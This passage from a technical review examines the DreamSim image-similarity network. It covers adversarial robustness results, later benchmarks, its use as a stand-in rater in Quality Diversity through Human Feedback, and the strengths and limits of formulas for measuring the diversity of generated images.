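Fu and colleagues took this to suggest that people making automatic judgments attend more to appearance than to category. But every image in a NIGHTS triplet belonged to the same category, so raters couldn't use category to choose between them. The drop on THINGS is therefore better evidence about the choice of training images than about human vision. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats similarity in appearance and similarity in category as different levels of human similarity and measures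 them with separate datasets. Such drops aren't unique to DreamSim. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) reports that models tuned for one perceptual task often get worse at others.

This could matter for a prompt like "a healthy breakfast". Bowls of porridge and yoghurt photographed from the same angle may look similar although they are different meals, while the same bowl of porridge may look very different in two kinds of light.

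The same tuning does help with some other visual tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several networks on NIGHTS and tested the resulting embeddings on tasks other than predicting similarity judgments. Errors in counting objects fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. When matching a customer's snapshot of a garment to a shop's photo of it, the joined network's first result was correct 13.5% of the time before tuning and 23.4% after. Estimates of depth and object outlines also improved in most comparisons, but classification of ordinary photographs got worse.

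The counting result is the most useful one here. Nobody told the raters to count, but many triplets differ in the number of objects, and Sundaram and colleagues suggest that number influenced which picture seemed closer. The tuned embeddings then encode number too. The researchers also repeated the tuning with equally large samples of other data. On counting and garment search, tuning on Zhang and colleagues' patches changed the results little and tuning on THINGS made them worse, so the gain came from these particular judgments and not just from extra training. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the loss on classification to the fact that pictures from two closely related categories can look alike. A network tuned to bring similar-looking pictures together will separate those categories less clearly.

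### Invisible changes that move the distance

Researchers had already shown that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could fool LPIPS. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, did the same to DreamSim within months of its release. For each test triplet, they used DreamSim's gradients to search for a small change to the reference image that would make it choose the wrong candidate. They limited the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values.

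| Size of change | DreamSim | DINO | LipSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.16% | 94.52% | 85.58% |
| 0.5 | 46.27% | 81.91% | 82.89% |
| 1.0 | 16.66% | 59.04% | 79.82% |
| 2.0 | 0.93% | 19.29% | 72.20% |

People would see the same picture after these changes and give the same answer, because each value in the image moves so little. DreamSim uses colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, here scaled between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even at size 2.0, the average change is little more than one step.

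Joining three networks did not protect DreamSim from attack. DINO alone, whose score on unaltered images matches that of the tuned version, was much more robust than DreamSim at every attack size. CLIP alone fell to 29.93% at the smallest size. An attack on the joined embedding can exploit its weakest part, so someone worried about manipulation might prefer the tuned DINO network, even though it is a point or two less accurate on unaltered images.

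A second attack is more troubling for anyone who measures variety. Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to move an image's embedding as far as they could with a change of size 1.0, rather than trying to flip an answer. Across 500 photographs, the average DreamSim distance between the original and the altered copy was about 0.6. Unaltered pictures at comparable distances from the originals showed quite different things. A variety measure based on DreamSim can therefore give a high score to two images that no one could tell apart.

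These attacks show that such images exist, but not that a generator will produce them. The attackers could calculate the best change to every pixel, whereas a generator that receives only scores lacks that information and would have to produce the pattern through its own weights. The risk is greater if training sends gradients through DreamSim, which the released software allows.

LipSim, their proposed repair, limits how fast an embedding can change. They designed the network f so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ is never more than ‖δ‖, and scaled all embeddings to length one. For two images x and z, the change in cosine distance is then at most

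|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(z)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The first step holds because f(z) has length one. The researchers trained this network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then tuned it on NIGHTS. It kept 72.20% agreement under the strongest attack in the table, but its agreement on unaltered images, 85.58%, is below that of the three original networks before tuning. The guarantee is also modest. For a change of size 0.14, far smaller than any in the table, the researchers could prove for only 62.88% of triplets that the answer was right and would stay right.

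### Independent tests and successors

DreamSim has done well in recent tests by other groups, at least when the question was close to the one it was trained on. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as an original. A low DreamSim distance predicted the answer "same", while similarity in pixel values didn't. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compares similarity measures on 10,000 pairs of texture images. Two crops from one real texture should be closer to each other than a real crop is to a synthetic one, and DreamSim gave that result more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS.

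*What Comes Next?* (2026) benchmarks systems that continue illustrated stories. Across 32 system configurations, the average DreamSim distance to the correct next image had a correlation of −0.98 with CLIP similarity. Averages over whole systems tend to correlate strongly, and the two measures could still disagree about individual images. But DreamSim contains a tuned copy of CLIP, so the two measures are not independent evidence when they favour the same system.

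Several newer measures target kinds of similarity that DreamSim covers poorly. *DiffSim* (2024) uses embeddings from inside an image generator and got the best results on two tests of artistic style. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) covers images that share a structure of relations but look different, and reports that existing measures missed this similarity even after tuning. *CLPIPS* (2026) tunes the older LPIPS on people's rankings of generated images, on the grounds that general measures still don't reproduce the judgments of particular users.

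The largest successor gives up the idea of a single distance. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgments on 24,342 triplets. People picked the odd one out with respect to a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background, or overall. Richard Zhang, who led the work on LPIPS and was a co-author of DreamSim, is also among the authors. The group kept split votes and trained a model that takes text as well as images, called TPIPS, to predict the shares. If s₂₃ is the model's similarity between the second and third images for the named aspect, then

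P(image 1 is the odd one out) = exp(s₂₃/τ) / (exp(s₂₃/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₁₂/τ)),

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities respond. Unlike the hinge loss in DreamSim, this objective treats a vote of three to two differently from a vote of five to none.

On the test triplets, two randomly chosen people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. DreamSim matched a randomly chosen person 50.5% of the time, LPIPS 46.2%, and TPIPS about 64.7%. DreamSim therefore covered about half the distance from chance to human agreement, a much weaker result than 96.2%. It was at a disadvantage because its input didn't specify which aspect people were judging, so it gave the same answer for lighting as for pose.

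TPIPS doesn't separate the aspects completely. When Wang and colleagues used it to compare pictures by the number of objects, with a pair of ducks as the reference, it scored other pairs of ducks higher than pairs of anything else. They also warn that their raters don't represent all viewers. TPIPS takes much more computation to run than DreamSim, partly because each image needs a new embedding for every aspect.

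## The network as a substitute rater: Quality Diversity through Human Feedback

Fu and colleagues built DreamSim to predict how people answer triplets. Within months, Ding, Zhang and colleagues used it to answer triplets that no person saw. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2024) describes their search method, which uses similarity judgments to learn what counts as variety. In the paper's image experiments, DreamSim supplied all of those judgments. An earlier version (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers fewer prompts but gives more detail about how people voted.

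Ding and colleagues object that developers mostly use RLHF to maximise average preference, which suits creative tasks badly. Variety is as hard to reduce to a rule as quality is, so they proposed learning it from people too, in a method called Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF).

### One solution per cell

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) proposed MAP-Elites, a form of quality diversity search. Most search algorithms return the best solution they find, but MAP-Elites returns the best it can find of each of many kinds. The user chooses how to score solutions and a few features in which they should vary. For a robot, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into intervals gives a grid of cells, such as one for tall, light robots.

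The algorithm starts with some random solutions and puts each in its cell. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's score and features. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, it stays there. If the cell already has an occupant, the better of the two stays. After many repetitions, the grid holds the fastest tall, light robot found so far, the fastest short, heavy one, and so on. The search is trying to raise

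total = Σ over cells of (the score of the best solution in that cell).

Unlike average reward, this objective gives no credit for copies of a picture, because they all fall into the same grid cell and only one of them counts.

Mouret and Clune found that keeping many kinds of solutions also helps the search, because a good solution for one cell is often an altered version of a solution from a distant cell. They warn that some cells may stay empty because no solution exists for them or because the search fails to find one.

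The grid's usefulness depends on its features. Earlier work on pictures of faces defined these features with text prompts, but for a prompt like "an image of a bear in a national park" it isn't obvious which features to choose. The AURORA method finds features automatically by looking for the main ways existing solutions differ. Ding and colleagues object that these differences may not be the ones that lead to new and better solutions, or the ones that people care about.

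### A map learned from triplets

QDHF learns the features from similarity judgments. For pictures, it starts with a CLIP embedding of 512 numbers, y, and reduces it to two numbers, z:

z = W·y.

W is a 2 × 512 matrix, so it has 1,024 weights. The two numbers in z are a picture's coordinates in a two-dimensional space, which MAP-Elites divides into a 20 by 20 grid of 400 cells.

Training adjusts W until distances on the map fit the similarity judgments. If someone judged picture 1 to be more like picture 2 than picture 3, the loss is

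loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is distance on the map and m is a margin. This is the same kind of hinge loss that Fu and colleagues used for DreamSim, applied to distances on the map. Because every picture's position depends on the same 1,024 weights, each correction shifts the whole map a little.

The map needs to be small because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 intervals per feature, three features would need 8,000 cells and six would need 64 million. Ding and colleagues also expect, on theoretical grounds, that a tight limit on the size of the representation will force it to keep only what is needed to predict the judgments.

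QDHF collects judgments in four rounds, at the first iteration and then 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through the search. The first solutions are random and often poor, so a map trained only on judgments about them may miss the differences between the good solutions found later. In each round, QDHF takes solutions from the current grid, collects a quarter of the total triplet judgments on them, retrains the map, and places the existing solutions on the new map before the search continues.

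*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), from the same month, describes a similar method. People look at three solutions and pick the most similar pair and the most different pair. Their answers rank all three pairwise distances, while an ordinary triplet compares only two of them.

### Tests with a known right answer

Ding and colleagues first tried QDHF on two simulated robot tasks in which the features that matter are known. In one, a robot arm with ten joints moves in a plane and must reach as many positions as possible. The position of its tip gives the two true features. In the other, a small robot must reach as many parts of a maze as possible. A program judged 1,000 triplets for the arm and 200 for the maze by comparing true distances.

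The researchers scored each run twice, once on every solution it had ever produced and once on the solutions left on its own map at the end. Each time, they sorted the solutions into a grid of the true features, added up the best scores, and scaled the total to a maximum of 100.

| Source of the features | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final map | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
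| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF, four rounds of judgments | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF, all judgments at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA, best result in each column | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF explored almost as well as a search that had the true features, but it was much worse at deciding what to keep. In the maze, its final map was no better than the one from AURORA, which uses no judgments. A person who asks for varied pictures receives the ones on the final map, so the columns for that map, where QDHF did worse, matter more for image generation.

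These tasks also suit the method unusually well. For the arm, QDHF's inputs were the sines and cosines of the angles at which the segments point. The tip's position is a weighted sum of those numbers, so some choice of W reproduces the true features exactly. The maze inputs likewise include the robot's final position. By contrast, two weighted sums of a CLIP embedding may not capture how pictures of bears differ.

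### DreamSim replaces the raters

For the image task, Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later model in the same family as the one that generated DreamSim's training pictures, without retraining it. Each solution was a block of 16,384 numbers that served as the starting noise for a picture, and the search altered a block by adding a little more noise. Solutions were ranked by CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The image task is therefore a search with learned features and involves no reinforcement learning, although it borrows from RLHF the idea of a model trained on human judgments.

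Ding and colleagues used the version of DreamSim with only the DINO network, which agrees with people on 94.6% of the unanimous test triplets. It supplied 10,000 answers, 2,500 in each round. They call it a "preference model", although its answers measure only similarity, not which picture is better.

The practical case for replacing human raters with the network is strong. DreamSim's raters took three seconds per judgment. At that pace, one person would need more than eight hours to give 10,000 answers, and the study covered 200 prompts. The search would also have to stop four times and wait for people. Fu and colleagues had already paid for the judgments used to train DreamSim, and anyone can reuse the network at almost no cost.

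The comparison method, best-of-n, generated pictures from random noise and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. To increase variety, a variant drew 100 blocks of noise for each new picture and used the one furthest from the previous block. On 100 prompts that each named a single subject, the average DreamSim distance between pairs of pictures for the same prompt was 0.405 for best-of-n, 0.412 for the variant and 0.517 for QDHF. The average CLIP scores were 67.64, 67.87 and 68.47. QDHF's pictures were more varied by DreamSim distance and matched their prompts at least as well.

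The paper gives the standard deviation of best-of-n's distances as 0.98, which must be a misprint. Cosine distances lie between 0 and 2, and values in that range with an average of 0.405 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.80. The variant's standard deviation was 0.102, so the intended number was probably 0.098. Ding and colleagues also give inconsistent picture counts. They report 200 iterations of five pictures, which makes 1,000, but write that QDHF and best-of-n each generated 2,000. If QDHF made 1,000, best-of-n had twice as many pictures to choose from. QDHF could deliver the stated 400 pictures only if every cell on the map was full, which MAP-Elites doesn't guarantee.

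The noise used for best-of-n could matter more. Ding and colleagues write that they drew it from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Stable Diffusion was trained to start from Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their description is accurate, best-of-n doesn't represent the generator's normal output, and the unusual noise may have made the best-of-n pictures more alike. QDHF's alterations add Gaussian noise, so its pictures could have moved away from the uniform starting noise during the search.

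Best-of-n is also easy to beat on variety, because it selects only for CLIP score. The image experiments didn't include a search with AURORA's features or the simplest alternative, which is to generate pictures at random and keep a set that is far apart by DreamSim's measure. The results therefore show that the whole system produces more varied pictures than best-of-n, but not how much DreamSim's labels contributed. The votes of human viewers are better evidence than DreamSim's measurements of the result, because DreamSim also supplied the labels.

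### What viewers thought

Ding and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each prompt, 50 workers compared a grid of QDHF's pictures with a grid from best-of-n, without knowing which was which. The grids held 16 pictures for the single-subject prompts and nine for another 100 prompts that described two objects with different attributes, such as "a red apple and a yellow banana".

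| Question | QDHF | Best-of-n | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| Which set fits the two-object prompt most accurately? | 52.8% | 40.6% | 6.4% |

Each row has 5,000 ratings, so luck can't explain these gaps, but the way the researchers chose the pictures might explain part of them. In the published examples, best-of-n's grid shows the pictures with the highest CLIP scores, which are likely to be typical, while QDHF's grid samples its map evenly. QDHF's pictures also appear in map order, which may make their variety easier to notice. In the bear example, the animals get smaller from left to right, and the landscape changes from rocky to green along the other axis.

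The Mechanical Turk raters earned one cent per evaluation, which doesn't encourage them to look carefully. In the 2023 study, 46 people who filled in an online form chose QDHF as more diverse 75.7% of the time and best-of-n 8.7% of the time. Careless answers from the Mechanical Turk raters could account for some of the difference between the two studies, although the later study also used many more prompts.

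Ding and colleagues conclude that most users saw more variety in QDHF's pictures and that a majority also preferred to have it. The percentages don't show that the variety caused the preference. Anywhere from 25.1% to 58.4% of ratings could have favoured QDHF on both questions. The lower limit is the amount by which 66.7% and 58.4% together exceed 100%. People may also have preferred QDHF's pictures for other reasons, such as a better match to the prompt.

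Quality could also influence how people judge diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories for both. One method's stories averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and relative to the other methods, people rated their diversity lower than an automatic measure did. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to call a set diverse when the stories in it are bad. If that also happens with pictures, some of the votes for "more diverse" may have been votes for "better".

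The two-object prompts avoid this difficulty because variety is clearly useful there. Image generators often mix up the objects' attributes, for example by drawing a red car when the prompt asks for a brown car and a red clock. If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, nine independent attempts have a 61% chance of including a correct one, while nine near-copies have little more than a 10% chance. QDHF's lead was smaller on these prompts, perhaps because a varied set can contain many different wrong pictures.

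### The astronaut, the city and the dog

Ding and colleagues' 2023 version lists the results for each of its six prompts. The table below compares the rise in DreamSim diversity from best-of-n to QDHF with the number of people, out of 46, who chose QDHF on each question.

| Prompt | Rise in DreamSim diversity | QDHF more diverse | QDHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| An astronaut riding a horse on Mars | 0.143 | 43 | 19 |
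| A bear in a national park | 0.141 | 36 | 24 |
| A person playing guitar | 0.134 | 36 | 29 |
| A cat on the sofa | 0.123 | 38 | 30 |
| Urban downtown | 0.060 | 31 | 20 |
| A dog in the park | 0.039 | 25 | 30 |

Across the six prompts, the rise in DreamSim diversity has a correlation of 0.90 with the votes for "more diverse" and −0.15 with the votes for "preferred". Six prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect a network trained on similarity to predict which sets look more varied and not which sets people prefer.

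On the astronaut prompt, the clearest case, nearly everyone found QDHF's pictures more diverse, yet more people preferred those from best-of-n. Ding and colleagues write in both versions that more than half of the users preferred best-of-n. But the votes in the 2023 version were 22 for best-of-n, 19 for QDHF and 5 undecided, so best-of-n won just over half of those who chose, not of all users. A three-vote lead could easily be luck, so the safer conclusion is that a large and obvious increase in variety did not make more people prefer QDHF's pictures. Users' comments suggested that people sometimes want less varied pictures that focus more on the content of the prompt. QDHF's pictures may also have matched the prompt slightly less well, since their average CLIP score was 71.85, against 72.15 for best-of-n.

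For the city prompt, the search produced both day and night scenes, but the variety was not obvious. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably doesn't generalise well to the varied appearance of cityscapes. In the 2023 version, they gave the same explanation for the dog prompt, suggesting that the network handled dog breeds and park scenes badly.

The numbers support this explanation only weakly. For dogs, DreamSim diversity was already 0.564 under best-of-n, the highest of the six prompts, and QDHF raised it to 0.603. DreamSim clearly detected differences between those pictures, and the search may have had little room to add more. The city pictures had low distances, 0.388 under best-of-n and 0.448 under QDHF. That could mean that DreamSim failed to detect differences between the cities or, equally, that the generator kept making similar ones. Human answers to triplet questions about the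 city pictures would have helped to separate these explanations.

QDHF did better on the guitar prompt than one would expect, given that DreamSim's training data contains very few people. It won 36 votes for diversity, though best-of-n won 8, its highest count on any prompt.

### Does the search need only similarity judgments?

Ding and colleagues conclude that an accurate model can replace human labellers in QDHF. Their argument relies on three premises: the search needs only similarity judgments from people, DreamSim predicts those judgments accurately, and the search tolerates some wrong answers.

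The algorithm itself needs only similarity judgments. Its loss depends only on which of two pictures is closer to the reference, and the CLIP score measures quality. Ding and colleagues note that these judgments can come from a person, a simple rule or an AI system. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* applies a related method to writing, with language models as the judges.

Ding and colleagues originally had the more ambitious aim of capturing what people find "interestingly different", but raters answering the triplet question aren't asked what is interesting. A human rater might have considered the pictures' purpose if the instructions had mentioned one. DreamSim receives only the images, so its answers can't depend on what they are for.

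Replacing people with DreamSim also changes what the four rounds accomplish. With human raters, each round would add new information about the pictures the search had just found. DreamSim doesn't change during the search, so all its information about human judgment comes from the triplets that Fu and colleagues collected in advance. Later rounds still help, because they fit the small map to DreamSim's distances in the region the search has reached. But they can't show whether those distances match how people would judge the new pictures.

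Unlike a person, DreamSim gives a numerical distance for every pair of images, so it is strange that QDHF keeps only which of two distances is smaller. One could instead fit the map to the distances themselves, or do without a map.

In *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026) search DreamSim's 768-number embeddings directly, without a grid. Each picture's score is its average distance to its nearest neighbours among the pictures that match the prompt better, so the search keeps pictures that either match the prompt well or are unusual. At first this rewarded mistakes. When the prompt asked for a roast turkey, the search kept a picture of a live one because it was far from all the roast ones, then produced more like it. Janmohamed and colleagues fixed this by rejecting any picture whose CLIP score was below a threshold.

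MAP-Elites has a similar weakness, because it can keep any picture that lands in an empty cell, however bad. QDHF's good average CLIP score suggests that this didn't happen often enough to spoil the results. But both searches need a separate measure of quality, since a DreamSim distance can't distinguish a welcome difference from a mistake.

### Does the network predict the judgments accurately?

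DreamSim's accuracy of about 95% was measured only on triplets where all the raters agreed. QDHF draws its triplets from the current grid without this filter, so people would disagree on many of them. However, DreamSim's training triplets resemble QDHF's in that both compare images Stable Diffusion generated from a single prompt.

It would also be unfair to compare DreamSim with a perfect rater, since two people disagreed on the unfiltered triplets about one time in five. If a researcher collects only one answer per triplet, the human labels will be quite noisy, and labels from a network that usually gives the majority's answer could be less so. This may be the best reason to expect the substitution to work, at least for differences that people notice at a glance.

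The search uses the flat map instead of DreamSim's distances, and some sets of judgments can't fit on a flat map. For example, an ordinary photograph of a bear might have six altered versions, each changed in one respect: at night, in snow, in watercolour, in close-up, with a cub and from behind. People would probably find each version more like the original than like any other version, because two versions differ from each other in two respects. On a flat map, every pair of versions would then have to be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the original, but six angles that large add up to more than 360 degrees. The map must therefore misrepresent some of the judgments, even if DreamSim's distances match them all.

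Ding and colleagues recommend checking the map on judgments held back from training. In the robot-arm task, the map's accuracy on these judgments rose and fell with the quality of the search, so a developer could use it to tell whether there were enough labels. With DreamSim as the rater, the same check measures how well the map agrees with DreamSim, and the accuracy would be just as high if DreamSim and people disagreed. Ding and colleagues report this accuracy for the arm but not for the pictures, and they ran no image search with human labels to compare with the DreamSim one.

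### Does the search tolerate wrong answers?

To test this, Ding and colleagues returned to the robot arm and reversed a share of the triplet answers at random.

| Answers reversed | Score, all solutions | Score, final map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

An error rate of 5% did almost no harm, but at 20% the final map's score fell by more than a third, and its standard deviation between runs rose from 0.9 to about 10. Ding and colleagues point out that QDHF with 20% errors still beat the error-free version that collects all its judgments at the start. On the final map, however, the scores were 35.4 and 31.8, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

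Random errors are the easiest to tolerate because they partly cancel. If a share ε of the answers is wrong at random, every kind of triplet pulls the map in the right direction with weight 1 − ε and in the wrong direction with weight ε. The net pull is roughly 1 − 2ε, which is 0.9 at an error rate of 5% and 0.6 at 20%. This pull is weaker but still in the right direction, and collecting more answers compensates.

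A network's errors don't cancel like this. DreamSim always gives the same answer for the same triplet, and it is likely to make similar mistakes on similar triplets. Suppose 5% of the triplets for a city prompt depend on the style of the buildings, and DreamSim gets every one of them wrong. The overall error rate is the same 5% that did no harm to the robot arm, but every answer about building style now pushes training in the wrong direction, and collecting more answers from DreamSim reinforces the error. The finished map might separate day from night well but put Gothic and modernist streets in the same cell, which keeps only the picture with the higher CLIP score.

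Errors with a pattern can do less damage than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared the two kinds in simulated robots that learn from preference judgments, using a training method that tries to filter out wrong labels. In some settings, errors tied to particular features of the movement badly damaged learning. But for a walking robot, errors on pairs that differed greatly in the force applied at the joints did less damage than random errors at the same rate, and the difference grew as the error rate rose. Li and colleagues also found that the mistakes of language models acting as raters resembled errors tied to features more than random ones.

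These experiments concern preference judgments, and QDHF has no filter for wrong labels, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from DreamSim. The effect of DreamSim's errors depends on which triplets it gets wrong. Ding and colleagues didn't have people answer any of the triplets that DreamSim answered during the search, so we don't know how many errors it made or what pattern they followed.

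## From distances between pairs to the diversity of a set

Ding and colleagues reduced many pairwise distances to one number for each method when they reported a DreamSim diversity of 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for best-of-n. DreamSim's training data doesn't show how to do this, because each judgment in it concerned three images rather than a whole set. Researchers have to choose a formula, and their choice can change which of two sets counts as more diverse.

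Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use three terms that are useful for comparing formulas. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over the kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. Combining these into a single score requires deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Computing the score from pairwise distances alone also assumes that they contain everything that matters, which is false for Goodman's coloured discs.

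### The average and the mean embedding

DreamSim diversity is the average distance over pairs. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, write it for two images x and x′ that a generator makes independently from the same prompt:

Div = E[1 − z(x)·z(x′)].

Here E means the expected value and z(x) is the image's DreamSim embedding scaled to length one, so the product is the cosine similarity. Since the two images are independent, the expected product is the product of the expectations. If m = E[z(x)] is the mean embedding, then

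Div = 1 − m·m = 1 − ‖m‖².

This is also the total variance of the embeddings, which is the sum of the variances of each entry. The total variance is E‖z‖² − ‖m‖², which equals 1 − ‖m‖² because every z has length one.

Identical images give identical arrows, whose mean has length one, so the diversity is zero. As the arrows spread out, they partly cancel, so the mean gets shorter and the diversity rises. Passaro and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.302 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which corresponds to a mean of length 0.84. After training with various methods, the diversity fell to between 0.095 and 0.225, which corresponds to lengths of 0.95 to 0.88.

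The identity makes the score quick to compute, but it also shows how much information the average discards. Any two groups whose mean embeddings have the same length get the same score, however the images are arranged around the mean.

For a set of n images, the average distance over distinct pairs is n/(n − 1) times 1 − ‖m‖², where m is now the mean of those n embeddings. The factor n/(n − 1) adds a third for four images and less than 2% for 64.

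Papers often report scores on different scales. *Adjoint Matching* (2024), which used the measure earlier, reports 56.53 for its untrained generator. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues averaged squared distances, so their 0.647 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.32. This is close to the 0.302 above, even though the prompts were different.

### Two kinds against four

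Suppose a generator makes k kinds of image equally often. Images of one kind have the same embedding, and any two kinds have cosine similarity c. Two random images are of the same kind with probability 1/k, in which case their distance is zero. Otherwise it is 1 − c. The average is therefore

Div = (1 − 1/k)(1 − c).

The first factor reflects variety and the second reflects disparity. When the kinds have unequal shares, the score also depends on balance, because the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/k. Two kinds in a ratio of nine to one score 0.18(1 − c), compared with 0.5(1 − c) for two equally common kinds.

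Two kinds with a cosine similarity of 0.2 score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while four kinds with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two kinds get the higher average, although an illustrator who wants several options would probably prefer the four. Adding more kinds also raises the score by less and less. At a fixed similarity c, going from two kinds to four adds a quarter of 1 − c, going from four to eight adds an eighth of it, and the score never exceeds 1 − c.

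The average distance can also be the same for two sets that differ in diversity. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) uses a toy similarity that equals 1 if two items share both of two features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. In the four cottage pictures, the features are medium (watercolour or photograph) and time of day (dawn or dusk). If a generator makes all four equally often, the average distance is 0.5. If it makes only watercolours at dawn and photographs at dusk, the average is still 0.5, even though half the combinations are missing.

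### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative is an "effective number" of different items, an idea they took from ecology. To compute the Vendi score of n images, put all their cosine similarities in an n × n table K and find the eigenvalues of K/n. These are numbers λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to one, and each gives the share of the embeddings' squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

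Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If every pair has similarity zero, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

For k equally common kinds, one eigenvalue is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k and the other k − 1 are (1 − c)/k. The two kinds at c = 0.2 have eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, which give a Vendi score of 1.96. The four kinds at c = 0.5 have one eigenvalue of 0.625 and three of 0.125, which give 2.93. The Vendi score therefore ranks the four kinds as more diverse, while the average ranks the two kinds higher. It also separates the cottage sets, with 2.83 for all four combinations and 2 for the opposite pair.

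The Vendi score depends on the number of images, so comparisons need equal sample sizes. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, the average distance is 0.3 for any number of images, but the Vendi score is 4.5 for 24 images and 7.2 for 100.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores with different "orders", which determine how much weight the large eigenvalues get. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The two kinds then score 1.67 and the four kinds 1.60, so the ranking switches back.

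### Counting kinds and measuring coverage

A more direct approach is to count the kinds. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) reviews one such measure, #Circles, which is the size of the largest subset in which every pair is farther apart than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, #Circles is two for the first example set and four for the second, which matches the number of kinds in each. With a threshold of 0.6, it is still two for the first set but falls to one for the second, because that set's kinds are only 0.5 apart.

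Counting the kinds in a group doesn't measure how evenly the group is divided among them. A group with 23 daylight portraits and one by lamplight has two kinds, the same as a group with twelve of each. The count also doesn't reflect how far apart the kinds are once the distance passes the threshold. Where a dataset has labelled categories, a classifier can do the counting without a threshold, but the count can still hide differences. Friedman and Dieng compared two image generators that both produced all 1,000 categories in their training data. The generators had Vendi scores of 867 and 747, against 944 for the original data.

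Recall instead measures how much of a reference set the new images cover. Liu and colleagues use the untrained generator's images as the reference. Each new image gets a sphere in embedding space that reaches its tenth-nearest neighbour among the new images. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. It can show which kinds of image training has removed, but it doesn't measure whether training has added new kinds or how often each kind appears. An image far from the others gets a very large sphere, which can make coverage look better than it is.

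CADS, a method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding during generation, illustrates the difference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it made images slightly further apart on average, raising DreamSim diversity from 0.374 to 0.390 (after halving Liu and colleagues' figures), but the images missed about a third of the reference images (recall was 0.66).

### Is 0.4 twice as different as 0.2?

All these measures except the classifier's count depend on the size of the distances, the average most directly. One pair at a distance of 0.4 and another at 0 have the same average as two pairs at 0.2. But DreamSim's training required only that the chosen image be closer by a small margin, which gives no reason to expect a pair at 0.4 to look twice as different as a pair at 0.2.

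Any transformation that keeps the distances in the same order leaves every triplet answer unchanged. One example is the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows, √(2 × cosine distance). With this distance, the average is 0.5 × √1.6 = 0.63 for the two kinds and 0.75 × √1 = 0.75 for the four kinds, so the set with four kinds now has the higher average. A network that matched every human triplet judgment with one distance would also match them all with the other, so those judgments can't determine which average is right. Liu and colleagues use both versions, squared distances to report diversity and plain ones to select images for training.

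Percentages depend on the choice of distance measure even more than rankings do. Passaro and colleagues report up to 29% more diversity than an existing method, based on scores of 0.225 and 0.174. If every pair's cosine distance had grown by 29%, the straight-line distances would have grown by only 14%.

The scale still isn't arbitrary in practice. The three original networks shaped it before any tuning, and on Ding and colleagues' six prompts, larger rises in DreamSim diversity mostly went with more votes for "more diverse". That is weak evidence, though, and Su and colleagues leave open how much people can perceive differences in diversity scores.

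### When the order of the scores is enough

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare methods, and Su and colleagues test measures by the order of the scores. The scale can matter even when only the order does, since changing it reversed the order of two averages in the straight-line example.

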